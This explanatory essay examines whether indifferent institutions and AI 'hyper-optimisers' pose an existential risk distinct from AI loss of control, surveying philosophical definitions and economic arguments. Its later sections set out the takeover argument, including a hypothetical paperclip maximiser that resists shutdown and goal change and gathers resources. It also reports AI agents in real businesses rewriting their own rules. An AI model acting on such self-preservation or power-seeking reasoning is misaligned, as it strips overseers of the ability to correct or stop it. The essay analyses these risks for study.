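# Whether institutions and AI systems that optimise without regard to human welfare are an existential risk, and how that claim differs from loss-of-control scenarios

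## What does the claim about hyper-optimisers say?

A hyper-optimiser is a powerful institution, AI system or combination of the two that pursues a narrow goal and does not value human welfare for its own sake. Some writers on AI argue that hyper-optimisers could slowly ruin humanity's long-run prospects even if no AI system ever seizes power. If they are right, companies and governments are among the dangers of advanced AI, and building AI that does what its makers intend would not be enough to make the future safe.

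The blogger Scott Alexander's 2016 essay *Ascended Economy?* was an early description of such a future. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, and each change raises profits. Later an automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials to other automated firms. If the same thing happens everywhere, banks, mines and factories lend to and buy from one another and the economy grows, but the growth benefits almost nobody.

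In a milder version of the claim, humans still own the firms that AI runs. The firms obey their shareholders, and output rises faster than ever before. But most people live on wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that about 60% of US national output has gone to labour for over a century, and that people can buy what they want mainly because they can do useful work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel conclude that if machines could do all of that work, the owners of capital, who have historically received 20 to 40% of income in rich countries, would eventually receive nearly all of it unless governments redistributed heavily.

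Few people own much capital to begin with. By Trammell and Patel's figures, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They would expect about 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same share of income and earned the same return. They do not forecast when full automation will come.

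People with less income tend to have less influence. People without jobs cannot strike, and customers with little money cannot do much harm with a boycott. They may still have the vote, but how much influence it would give them in such an economy is disputed.

In this milder version, every machine follows its owner's instructions. The scenario therefore differs from loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems and have no clear way to regain that ability. Some writers still class both as existential risks. An existential risk is a risk of existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of all or most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise.

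### Optimisers, proxies and misalignment

An optimiser, roughly, is something that pushes the world toward a target and keeps pushing when something gets in the way. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines the idea more carefully, as a system that tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of end states, and that still gets there after a disturbance. One of his examples is a team of builders with a blueprint. If somebody removes a few walls overnight, the builders put them back the next day. Another is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414.

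Flint's definition of an optimiser covers teams of people, so it covers companies and ministries. It also covers a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, so the term is not alarming in itself.

Researchers who study machine learning often use a stricter definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. A company fits this definition awkwardly because, although its managers compare plans and set targets, its objective may not be represented in any single place. Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, concedes that the terminology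 in this area is not settled.

The broad sense is enough for the claim about hyper-optimisers, because the claim depends on whether the push toward the target survives interference. A company may keep pursuing the same quarterly figure after a scandal, a new regulation and a change of chief executive, and it matters little here whether that figure is written down in one place.

The quarterly figure is a proxy, a measurable target such as profit or engagement that stands in for what people care about. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) uses test scores as an example. A school system wants good education, which is hard to measure, so it rewards scores, and teachers begin to teach to the test. According to a University of Bonn interview about the paper (2023), the function an AI uses to rate its options is also only a proxy for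 what its makers want, because complex human goals seem hard to translate fully into mathematics.

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from what the people concerned want. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which engineers train a program to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door is red. The program may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and nobody can tell which during training. If it learned to go to red things, it will go to red objects instead of the door when placed in a maze with blue doors.

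Kulveit and colleagues use the same vocabulary for whole societies. They call an economy or a state aligned to the degree that it gives humans what they want, individually or collectively, so an aligned economy or state may still be unjust.

The definition of misalignment refers to "the people concerned", so whether a system is misaligned depends on which people are meant. The software that runs the battery company does what the shareholders ask, so it is aligned by their standard. But the company, and perhaps the economy around it, is misaligned by the standard of people who have lost their wages. An AI that follows its instructions perfectly can therefore still be part of a hyper-optimiser.

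"Hyper-optimiser" is not a standard term, and the closest term in the literature has a different meaning. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an essay written for a contest on AI risk, uses "hyper-optimization" for the drive to cut a chance of failure from one in a billion to one in a trillion. In the essay's example, a machine ordered to keep a cup on a table for a week rearranges the atoms of the solar system to make success slightly more likely. A hyper-optimiser need not be such a perfectionist. A very powerful firm that settles for a decent profit would qualify, provided that human welfare carried no weight of its own in the firm's decisions.

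### Hostility, indifference and concern that pays

The claim about hyper-optimisers concerns indifference to human welfare, where harm is a by-product of pursuing some other goal. A government that sets out to exterminate a minority is hostile rather than indifferent, because those people's suffering or death is its goal. The best-known fictional case of indifference is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* observes that such a machine has no interest in torturing anyone. It might still destroy humanity to make a few more paperclips.

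Alexander's automated companies are indifferent in the same way. He expects that one would pave over the Amazon for a profit, as human-run companies already do, and that it might not even recognise this as wrong unless somebody had built human ethics into it.

Unlike a hostile actor, which will accept a loss in order to do harm, an indifferent one will stop once the harm costs more than it earns. Outsiders can therefore restrain it to some extent with taxes, fines and lawsuits, although Alexander complains that regulated companies look for loopholes and sometimes take over the regulator.

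An institution's concern for people can fall between indifference and real care, lasting only as long as the institution benefits from it. A factory owner who needs healthy, literate workers may build a clinic and a school, which make the workers better off. Kulveit and colleagues believe that modern institutions do much of their good because they need people in this way. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has reason to listen to them, but it would have much less reason if its revenue came mostly from taxes on AI profits. They add that this dependence is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

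An institution that helps people only because it needs them can build the same clinics and schools as one that genuinely cares about them. The difference appears only when helping people stops being useful to the institution. The definition of a hyper-optimiser includes the words "of its own" for this reason. An institution can treat people well for generations and still meet the definition if it would stop as soon as it no longer needed them.

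### People, machines and mixtures

The oldest candidates for hyper-optimisers are institutions staffed by humans. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 essay, compares profit-maximising firms with the dangerous AI in thought experiments. It concludes that firms have added a great deal of value but harm people in some important cases, and that they are very good at getting what they need.

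The comparison has limits. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, acknowledges that companies resemble what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, but Bostrom reserves that term for hypothetical systems far more powerful than any present human group. Companies also consist of people with their own purposes, such as the inventor, the workers and the chief executive in Alexander's story, any of whom can object, leak a document or quit.

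An AI system has no staff who might refuse, so any scruples it has come from its design and training. The software that chooses posts for a social media feed somewhat resembles a hyper-optimiser, because it scores each candidate post and shows the user whatever scores best.

An institution run largely by AI combines the two. It can own property and sign contracts as any company can, while software makes most of the decisions. A real but very small example appeared in 2026, when Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, bought three small digital businesses and put a network of AI agents in charge. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. According to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026), one of the businesses has more than doubled its monthly revenue, another earns 3% less than when Skyfall bought it, and the third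 is too new to judge. At one point two of the agents got stuck handing the same job back and forth. The network then changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent to settle such disputes.

Another company, Andon Labs, has AI agents running a shop and a café. According to Fortune (2026), the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, read the résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offers. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent running the company's San Francisco shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, although the agent had forgotten the policy it had written.

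None of these businesses is a hyper-optimiser, because none has significant power. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, found that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI costs at least as much to run as the café takes in. People are also still involved. Andon Labs is the legal employer of the two workers at its San Francisco shop and guarantees their pay, so their livelihoods do not depend on an AI's decisions.

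### Three questions in one claim

The claim that hyper-optimisers are an existential risk, and a different one from loss of control, runs together three questions.

1. Would the outcome count as an existential catastrophe?
2. Could the process reach that outcome?
3. Does it differ in kind from losing control of an AI?

The first depends on definitions and on what makes humanity's future worth having. The second is about economics and politics, and evidence can bear on it directly. The third is about how to classify dangers, which affects who should work on them and with what tools.

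An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose AI runs the economy and the state taxes it enough to give everyone a comfortable income, but a few thousand owners permanently make every important decision. A philosopher might call this an existential catastrophe because humanity can no longer choose its own future, yet doubt that any democracy would let it happen and regard it as a slower form of loss of control. An economist might think it quite likely, see no catastrophe in a life of secure leisure, and agree that it is a slower form of loss of control. A lawyer might find it neither likely nor terrible and still insist that it differs in kind from a machine that resists shutdown, since these owners can switch off any machine they like.

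Real writers disagree in similar ways. Kulveit and colleagues answer yes to the first two questions. On the third, they contrast an abrupt takeover with their own scenario, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions stop depending on them. But they also call this a gradual loss of control of our own civilisation, which makes the distinction less clear. Alexander finds the automated economy he describes pointless, and he does not expect it to arrive, because he thinks a superintelligent AI would probably come out of some laboratory first. He thinks that if it did arrive, regulating companies would turn into the familiar problem of giving an AI the right goals, so his answer to the third question leans toward no.

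*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) addresses the second question by criticising the mechanisms in two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including one by Kulveit and colleagues. Matthew Barnett, a writer who spends much of his time arguing against the case for AI risk, thinks it unlikely that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AI systems with their own goals to find a place within existing society.

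## Can a slow process be an existential catastrophe?

Whether a world run by hyper-optimisers would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on the definition, and philosophers have proposed several since 2002. An asteroid that kills everyone qualifies under all of them, but less dramatic cases qualify under only some. One such case is a world two hundred years from now in which people are healthy, housed and well entertained. AI systems run the companies and the ministries, and nobody needs human work. No AI system has rebelled, and most people live more comfortably than their ancestors did, but what people want has no effect on where the economy or the state is heading.

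### Whimpers and flawed futures

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, because they could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A terminal harm need not kill anyone, and his examples for a single person include a life sentence in prison.

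He then divided existential risks into four classes:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster.
- **Crunches:** human life goes on, but humanity never becomes posthuman, which roughly means gaining abilities far beyond those of people today.
- **Shrieks:** a posthuman civilisation arises, but it is a very narrow slice of what was possible and desirable, perhaps because one selfish mind controls it.
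- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation arises and then drifts, gradually but irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or almost disappeared.

Slow catastrophes have been part of the concept of existential risk from the start. One of those that Bostrom calls "whimpers" is a race to colonise space, in which colonisers that put all their resources into sending out more colonisers displace the rest. A whimper may take a very long time to unfold, but he warns that choices made soon could set humanity on an irreversible course, and that the only workable defence may be never to start on it.

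The world in which people live comfortably but no longer matter could be what Bostrom calls a whimper, if its machine economy keeps drifting away from anything worth having, or a shriek, if it settles early into one poor arrangement. It is neither if people can reverse it. Bostrom classes even a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade as an endurable risk, because humanity could eventually recover.

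*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) gives the better-known version of the definition. An existential risk now threatens either to wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in a desirable way. The paper also replaces the earlier classes of existential risk. The most relevant new class is "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. This means that only a small part of the possible value ever comes about and that nobody can feasibly fix the flaw. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines without consciousness replace biological minds, and the future is rich and capable but "in a relevant sense uninhabited". In another,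 a future that starts well deteriorates through economic competition among machine intelligences.

The comfortable world fits this class if pleasant but powerless lives are a small part of what the future could have held. But Bostrom also requires existential risks to be at least "crushing", which he explains as death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. Quality of life in the comfortable world is not drastically lower than ours. Since he still counts flawed realisations as crushing, he must be comparing them with what could have been. Someone who compared the same world with the present would conclude that it is not an existential catastrophe.

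### Potential and expected value

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He uses "potential" to mean all the futures open to humanity, including those that depend on tools nobody has invented yet. Because this already includes everything humanity could ever reach, any loss of potential is permanent.

Ord recognises three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". The comfortable world could only be the third kind. "Terrible" sounds wrong for a world with good hospitals, but that world may still be locked in and have little or no value.

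Defining an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential creates a problem when a small chance of recovery remains. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. Calling the takeover an existential catastrophe would turn out to be wrong if humanity did escape, because the loss would not have been permanent. But not calling it one would exclude the kind of event the concept was meant to cover.

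They solve this by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units and a captive one is worth nothing. If the regime's arrival cuts the chance of a free future from 80% to 5%, expected value falls from 80 to 5, and that is a catastrophe whatever happens afterwards. An escape would then be the opposite, which they call an existential eucatastrophe. If the last hope of escape disappeared instead, that would be a second catastrophe.

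This makes it easier to prove that the comfortable world is an existential catastrophe. One only has to show that people's loss of influence removed most of the expected value of the future, even if they might later regain that influence.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys the range of definitions and distinguishes four approaches, which differ on whether the comfortable world counts as an existential catastrophe.

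The narrowest definition of existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. A slow process that leaves everyone alive does not meet this definition. Greaves considers extinction a useful concept but too narrow, because it leaves out outcomes that would be about as bad.

If an existential catastrophe is defined by the value actually lost, whether a gradual loss of human influence counts as one depends on what happens afterwards. Under this definition, if people regain their influence a century later and flourish for a million years, no existential catastrophe took place. Nobody alive at the time could be certain either way. A definition based on expected value looks at how far humanity's prospects fell, so a lucky recovery does not change the answer.

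Potential is harder to define, and Greaves considers three readings. The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. On this reading potential hardly ever falls, because almost nothing is strictly impossible (even after extinction, she notes, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together). The second is the expected value of the future, assuming humanity does the best it can. She rejects this too, since many of the scenarios people worry about are bad precisely because nobody expects humanity to act well. Her objection applies especially to hyper-optimisers. Millions of people acting together could perhaps stop the battery company and its trading partners, but the worry is that they won't. The third reading is simply the expected value of the future, and she concludes that this is what potential amounts to.

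### Events and instalments

Several of these definitions contain the word "event", and a gradual decline does not look like one. Ord explicitly defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, not a combination of many. He grants that smaller failings could add up to a terrible outcome, such as people hurting one another indefinitely or letting the ages pass without doing anything worthwhile, but he would not call that outcome the result of a catastrophe. On its own, this passage would exclude most institutional erosion, in which optimising institutions slowly wear down human welfare or influence without any takeover.

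Other passages in Ord's book suggest the opposite, and Michael Aird collects several of them in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, which he wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis. Ord's main concern about climate change is that people alive now might "all but lock in" a disaster that arrives much later. When he estimates the chance of a catastrophe in the next hundred years, he dates a delayed one by its point of no return, after which recovery is no longer realistic, though the worst effects may come centuries later.

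Ord's statements are consistent if the decisive event is passing the point of no return. This reading works well when there is a clear moment, such as a constitutional change that nobody can undo. But when the chance of recovery falls gradually, from 60% to 59% to 58% and so on, any choice of where the point of no return lies would be arbitrary.

Aird argues that humanity's potential could disappear slowly, or without anyone noticing. He quotes Ord's remark that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, simply locking in the present state would be an existential catastrophe. Ord compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child does not suffer that day, but the harm may last a lifetime. Aird observes that discussions of existential risk usually feature events with a beginning, an end and noticeable destruction, such as an engineered pandemic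 or an AI that suddenly turns on its makers. He also points to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which the world goes badly wrong but there is never a point when people generally agree that it has.

A thought experiment from Greaves supports the claim that an existential catastrophe can go unnoticed. A dictatorship takes over the world with the help of powerful AI, and a resistance movement forms. Only the regime's inner circle knows that the technology has made its rule permanent, and everyone else rationally goes on hoping for its fall for generations. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened when the regime took power. If people later discovered that the regime was permanent, they would be learning of a loss they had already suffered.

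A catastrophe may therefore be invisible, and a numerical example helps in judging whether it may also be gradual. Suppose humanity's future loses 1% of its remaining expected value every year. After *n* years, the share left is 0.99ⁿ. After one year it is 99%, and few people would call that year a catastrophe. After 200 years it is about 13%, so about 87% of the original value has been lost.

One of the definitions that Greaves examines suits this case because it compares two dates and does not require a single cause. An existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier and a later date if

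E₁ − E₂ > α(E₁ − E₀)

E₁ is the expected value of the future at the earlier date, E₂ is the expected value at the later date, and E₀ is the value if humanity went extinct instantly and painlessly. The fraction α sets how large a loss must be to count as an existential catastrophe. She suggests that either 90% or 50% would be reasonable. If E₀ is zero, the 1% decline passes the 50% mark in year 69 and the 90% mark in year 230, so a decline lasting 200 years would count under the 50% threshold but not the 90% one.

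| Definition | Is a loss of 1% a year for 200 years an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|
| Extinction | No, because people survive |
| Value actually lost | Only if the value never returns and the whole decline counts as one event |
| Expected value lost through a single event | No, if each year is a separate event |
| Expected value lost between two dates | Yes at a threshold of 50%, no at 90% |
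| Potential, as the best future still possible | No, as long as recovery is possible at all |
| Potential, as Ord defines it | Only if one of the years was a point of no return that left very little |
| Potential, as Bostrom defines it | Yes, if the loss is drastic and nobody can undo it |

Expected value is an average over possible futures, so the starting figure already includes any decline that was certain from the beginning. For the loss in the example to build up year by year, each year must have had some chance of going better. Perhaps parliament could have passed a reform that restored people's influence, and each year it did not. If nobody could have stopped the decline once it began, the entire loss belongs to the moment when it became unstoppable, and that moment was a decisive event even if it looked unremarkable. Ord's point of no return is a good way to date an unstoppable decline,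 but a decline that can still be stopped needs a definition that lets losses add up.

Greaves herself slightly prefers a different approach, which measures how much expected value would fall if a given event happened. She prefers it because the two-date version relies on objective chances, the kind President Kennedy had in mind when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". It is unclear which science would supply such chances. Her preferred version can still cover slow erosion if 200 years of it may count as one event.

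Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that people think more naturally about events than about non-events. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, it would be odd to describe this as a catastrophe lasting billions of years. The same point weakens the claim that a world which merely fails to improve is a catastrophe. It is a much weaker reason to deny that erosion is one, because in erosion people start with good prospects and lose them. Existential catastrophes matter because of the size of the loss, and losing 87% of the future is as great a loss over two centuries as in an afternoon.

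Whether humanity could recover probably matters more than how quickly the harm happens. Ord's people who waste the ages may still be able to do better, and Aird likewise distinguishes destroying humanity's potential from keeping it but never using it well. The people in the comfortable world might be in either position. Their potential is intact if they could take back control of the economy next year but prefer to watch films, and it is gone if no realistic effort could succeed, however gently they lost it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller harms from AI build up to an existential catastrophe, also needs an explanation of why society could not recover.

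### Who wants the dystopia?

Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias into three types by how many of the people living in them want them. In an undesired dystopia nobody does, in an enforced one some do, and in a desired one most do, according to the dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

The familiar fictional dystopias, such as the one in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, are enforced. A ruling group benefits and makes everyone else comply.

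Undesired dystopias are stranger, because it is not obvious why a world that nobody wants would last. The usual answer is that what is sensible for each person can be disastrous for everyone together. The EA Forum entry borrows an extreme example from Scott Alexander, in which a society has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and if anyone breaks either rule, everyone else must unite to kill that person. All the citizens hate the system, but each obeys because the others would kill anyone who stopped.

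Indifferent institutions fit best here, because nobody in Alexander's story of the battery company chooses the economy that results. The inventor, the workers and the chief executive might all have rejected it if asked.

But the same institutions could also produce the other types. If a few thousand owners enjoy the arrangement and use their machines to defend it, the dystopia is enforced, even though the machines are indifferent. The dystopia could also be desired. In Bostrom's example, retold in the EA Forum entry, people hand over more and more of their activity to digital copies of themselves or to AI agents, until no conscious being is left. That could happen because computers cannot be conscious, or because unconscious software is cheaper to run and displaces conscious software. Onlookers would think the society was thriving. Ord's examples of desired dystopias, which Aird quotes, include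 a world whose people never recognise some serious injustice and therefore continue it forever.

A single world could pass through all three. People might drift into an automated economy that none of them wanted, find that a small group now defends it, and have grandchildren who cannot imagine living any other way. Escaping would require something different at each stage. People who all dislike the system mainly need a way to act together. They also need power if an armed ruling group defends it. If most people are content, someone has to persuade them that anything is wrong.

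### Misery today and potential lost

Widespread misery is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Ord retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a nuclear war kills 99% of humanity. In Ord's version, the survivors endure centuries of darkness before they rebuild. This would be among the worst things that ever happened, but it would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity's future would still be open. Ord also mentions the Black Death, which killed between 20% and 50% of Europe's people but did not destroy European civilisation.

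People can also live well in a world that has lost most of its potential. Bostrom cares very little about how good life is just after humanity reaches technological maturity. A civilisation that begins with one planet would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually use, so nearly all the value lies far ahead. He calls a delay of several million years "brief". According to the EA Forum entry, classical utilitarianism implies that even a world where everyone lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries could be a dystopia if it lasted forever and ruled out something much better.

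Many people will find that last verdict absurd, but they can still accept the general point, which implies that falling wages alone are weak evidence of an existential catastrophe. Trammell and Patel estimate that inequality would be extreme after full automation. That would be an injustice, but one that a later government could correct. It would affect humanity's long-term potential only if the inequality also took away the means of correcting it.

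The definitions are also loose about how much potential must be lost. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but says that most of our potential must be gone and very little left. Aird would add "the vast majority" to the definition. He calls smaller permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes", a category that would include a loss of 40%, and insists that they can still be important.

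The baseline for measuring the loss matters even more than the percentage. An essay on *Better Futures* from Forethought, a research organisation, roughly holds that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that a future in which it survives will probably be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. Suppose that the best feasible future is worth 100, that we should expect one worth 8, and that hyper-optimisers reduce that expectation to 3. The loss is only 5% of the value of the best feasible future, but it is more than 60% of the value we could reasonably expect, which passes a 50% threshold for lost expected value.

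Measuring from the best future also has the odd consequence that a permanent future worth 8 would be a flawed realisation in Bostrom's sense, with or without hyper-optimisers. As Cotton-Barratt and Ord put it, his definition compares humanity with its most optimistic potential, so merely failing to achieve something wonderful counts as a catastrophe. Anyone who blames hyper-optimisers for ruining the future should therefore use expected value, which lets us ask how much worse they made it.

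A process can matter without being an existential catastrophe itself, by making one more likely. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls anything that does this an existential risk factor, and anything that makes such a catastrophe less likely an existential security factor. According to Ord, the collapse of civilisation is an existential catastrophe if civilisation can never recover. If it could recover, the collapse is still a risk factor, because the weakened survivors would be more likely to die out in the next disaster.

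Institutional erosion could be an existential catastrophe in itself or a risk factor for one. One way to tell these apart is to imagine that people lose their influence over the economy and the state but nothing else ever goes wrong, so no war or pandemic follows and no AI system escapes control. If the future would still be ruined, the erosion itself is the catastrophe. If not, the erosion could still be a risk factor, for example by leaving voters unable to stop a reckless weapons programme. The claim that erosion is a risk factor is much easier to defend because it does not require the erosion to be permanent, since a generation without influence would be long enough for something terrible to happen.

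### Whose future counts?

Most of the philosophers use "humanity" to mean more than human beings. Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, because he sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what is valuable. In his view, it might be good for our descendants to change so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, and preventing all such change forever might itself be an existential catastrophe. Ord concentrates on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, but he would include any new moral agents that humans created.

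Greaves goes further, writing that if AI systems replaced humans as the dominant beings on Earth, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided they had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. Even AI systems that felt nothing might be acceptable successors if they created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

On these definitions, an automated economy could completely displace humans without causing an existential catastrophe, as long as its AI systems flourished. The argument for accepting this is that we should not favour humans simply because they are human. A mind that can suffer, love and make discoveries does not obviously matter less because it runs on a chip, and many people who once limited moral concern to their own tribe or nation now think they were wrong.

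The other side regards this as a trap. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, distinguishes "x-risk", which threatens all Earth-originating intelligent life, from "hx-risk", which threatens humans. A future in which humans disappeared and blissful AI systems inherited the cosmos would involve enormous hx-risk but negligible x-risk. The essay attributes this way of thinking to utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, and warns that they hold influential jobs at AI companies. It cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior. It says that the great majority of the public rejects this outlook and that letting it guide the technology would be profoundly undemocratic. The essay prefers a morality in which people may care more about those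 closer to them, as parents do about their children.

The broad definition of humanity does not depend on utilitarianism, however. Ord uses it because moral agents can work out what is right and act on it, and a person can accept that reason without wanting to maximise anything. Accepting the definition also does not mean excusing murder. Under it, a future that begins with the murder of eight billion human beings could still avoid existential catastrophe, but the murders would be wrong all the same.

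Still, the critics have a point about what the broad definition leaves out. People alive today have claims of their own, which happy successors would not satisfy. Bostrom himself quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the human future as a shared project and says that its continuity with the past matters to us, much as continuity does in a single life. A society of contented machines that had forgotten human languages, families and quarrels might have very high total wellbeing, but that project would have ended.

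Nobody knows yet whether AI systems can be conscious, and this makes any irreversible step more dangerous. The same advanced civilisation could be full of happy minds or, in Bostrom's phrase, uninhabited. Bostrom argues that when we are this unsure about what is valuable, we should preserve our ability to recognise it and to steer accordingly. That would be a reason not to let institutions displace people now, even for someone who would welcome AI successors later.

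To argue that human powerlessness is an existential catastrophe, someone who counts only human potential only has to show that the powerlessness is permanent and that people have lost enough. Someone who counts the potential of all Earth-originating intelligent life must also show that the machines do not lead good lives either, because the definition of a hyper-optimiser mentions human welfare but not AI welfare.

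## What is a loss-of-control scenario?

The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity's potential describes an AI takeover rather than a slow decline. In a takeover, a capable AI system pursues a goal that nobody intended, and people try to stop it but fail. This is one kind of loss of control, but people can also lose control of AI systems without a takeover. The worry is about as old as computing. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* when he raised it.

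### Paperclips and power

The argument begins with the orthogonality thesis. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, explains that almost any ultimate goal, however outrageous, is compatible with any level of intelligence. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal. A navigation app that finds the fastest route home would need only a small change to find the slowest one just as well.

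A truly intelligent machine would probably realise that people think making paperclips is pointless, but it could still pursue that goal, because knowing what people value is different from valuing it. A fraudster, for example, can understand what victims value without caring about it. The thesis is only that intelligence alone does not rule out strange goals, not that they are likely.

The next step is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any ultimate goal. Häggström's examples are self-preservation and acquiring resources. Suppose a company puts Bostrom's paperclip maximiser in charge of a factory. The system works out that it will make no paperclips if somebody switches it off, and fewer if somebody gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. More steel, electricity and money would let it make more paperclips. People use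 steel and electricity too, and they might switch it off. A machine built to collect stamps would reach much the same conclusions.

This step requires an agent that plans. An ordinary paperclip press doesn't resist being unplugged, because it does not represent the future in which it has stopped. Even a planner might not seek power. A system that has to make a thousand paperclips by Friday can probably do so without fighting anyone, and starting a fight might make it miss the deadline. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that have long-term, open-ended goals and would have a good chance of winning.

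Häggström gives two reasons to expect that machines could become capable enough to win. Evolution is imperfect, so humans are unlikely to be anywhere near the highest possible intelligence, and thinking seems to be a kind of information processing that could run on a chip as well as in a brain. He rejects the objection that software without robot bodies can only produce text, because AI agents already use tools on the internet and a persuasive system could get people to do its physical work.

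The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the whole argument as a chain of premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The argument concerns AI systems that have advanced capabilities, can make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. He estimated the probability of each premise by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

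| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Does it need a planning agent? |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Yes, by definition |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Partly, because planners must be what people want to build |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | Yes |
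| Some systems in use seek power in unintended and very damaging ways | 65% | Yes |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Yes |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

Multiplying the estimates gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

The third, fourth and fifth premises depend most on planning, because only a system that plans has a reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. The last premise concerns the philosophical question about permanent powerlessness, and the answer is the same whether people lose power to a scheming AI system or to an economy that disregards their welfare. Someone who doubts that AI systems will ever scheme can therefore reject most of Carlsmith's premises and still worry about hyper-optimisers.

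### Where the argument can fail

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways humanity could survive, each of which makes one of the premises false.

In a technical plateau, building extremely powerful AI turns out to be too hard. Defenders of this view argue that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, so "superintelligence" may not be a coherent idea, or that larger language models will never learn to plan. Cappelen and colleagues reply that danger may not require superintelligence, because millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities, running much of the economy and many weapons, could be dangerous through their numbers. They add that obstacles to today's methods may delay progress by decades but are unlikely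 to stop it for millennia. The doubt about planning also looks weaker now, because in tests that the AI company Anthropic described in 2026, single AI agents worked on one task for 10 to 34 hours.

In a cultural plateau, humanity bans dangerous AI research. This would contradict Carlsmith's second premise, or at least stop people from acting on their incentives. The main objection is that AI development is a race. Each company or country that continues gains a great deal and bears only part of the risk, and if it stops, its rivals can still continue. A ban also becomes harder as people build AI into their work, government and private lives.

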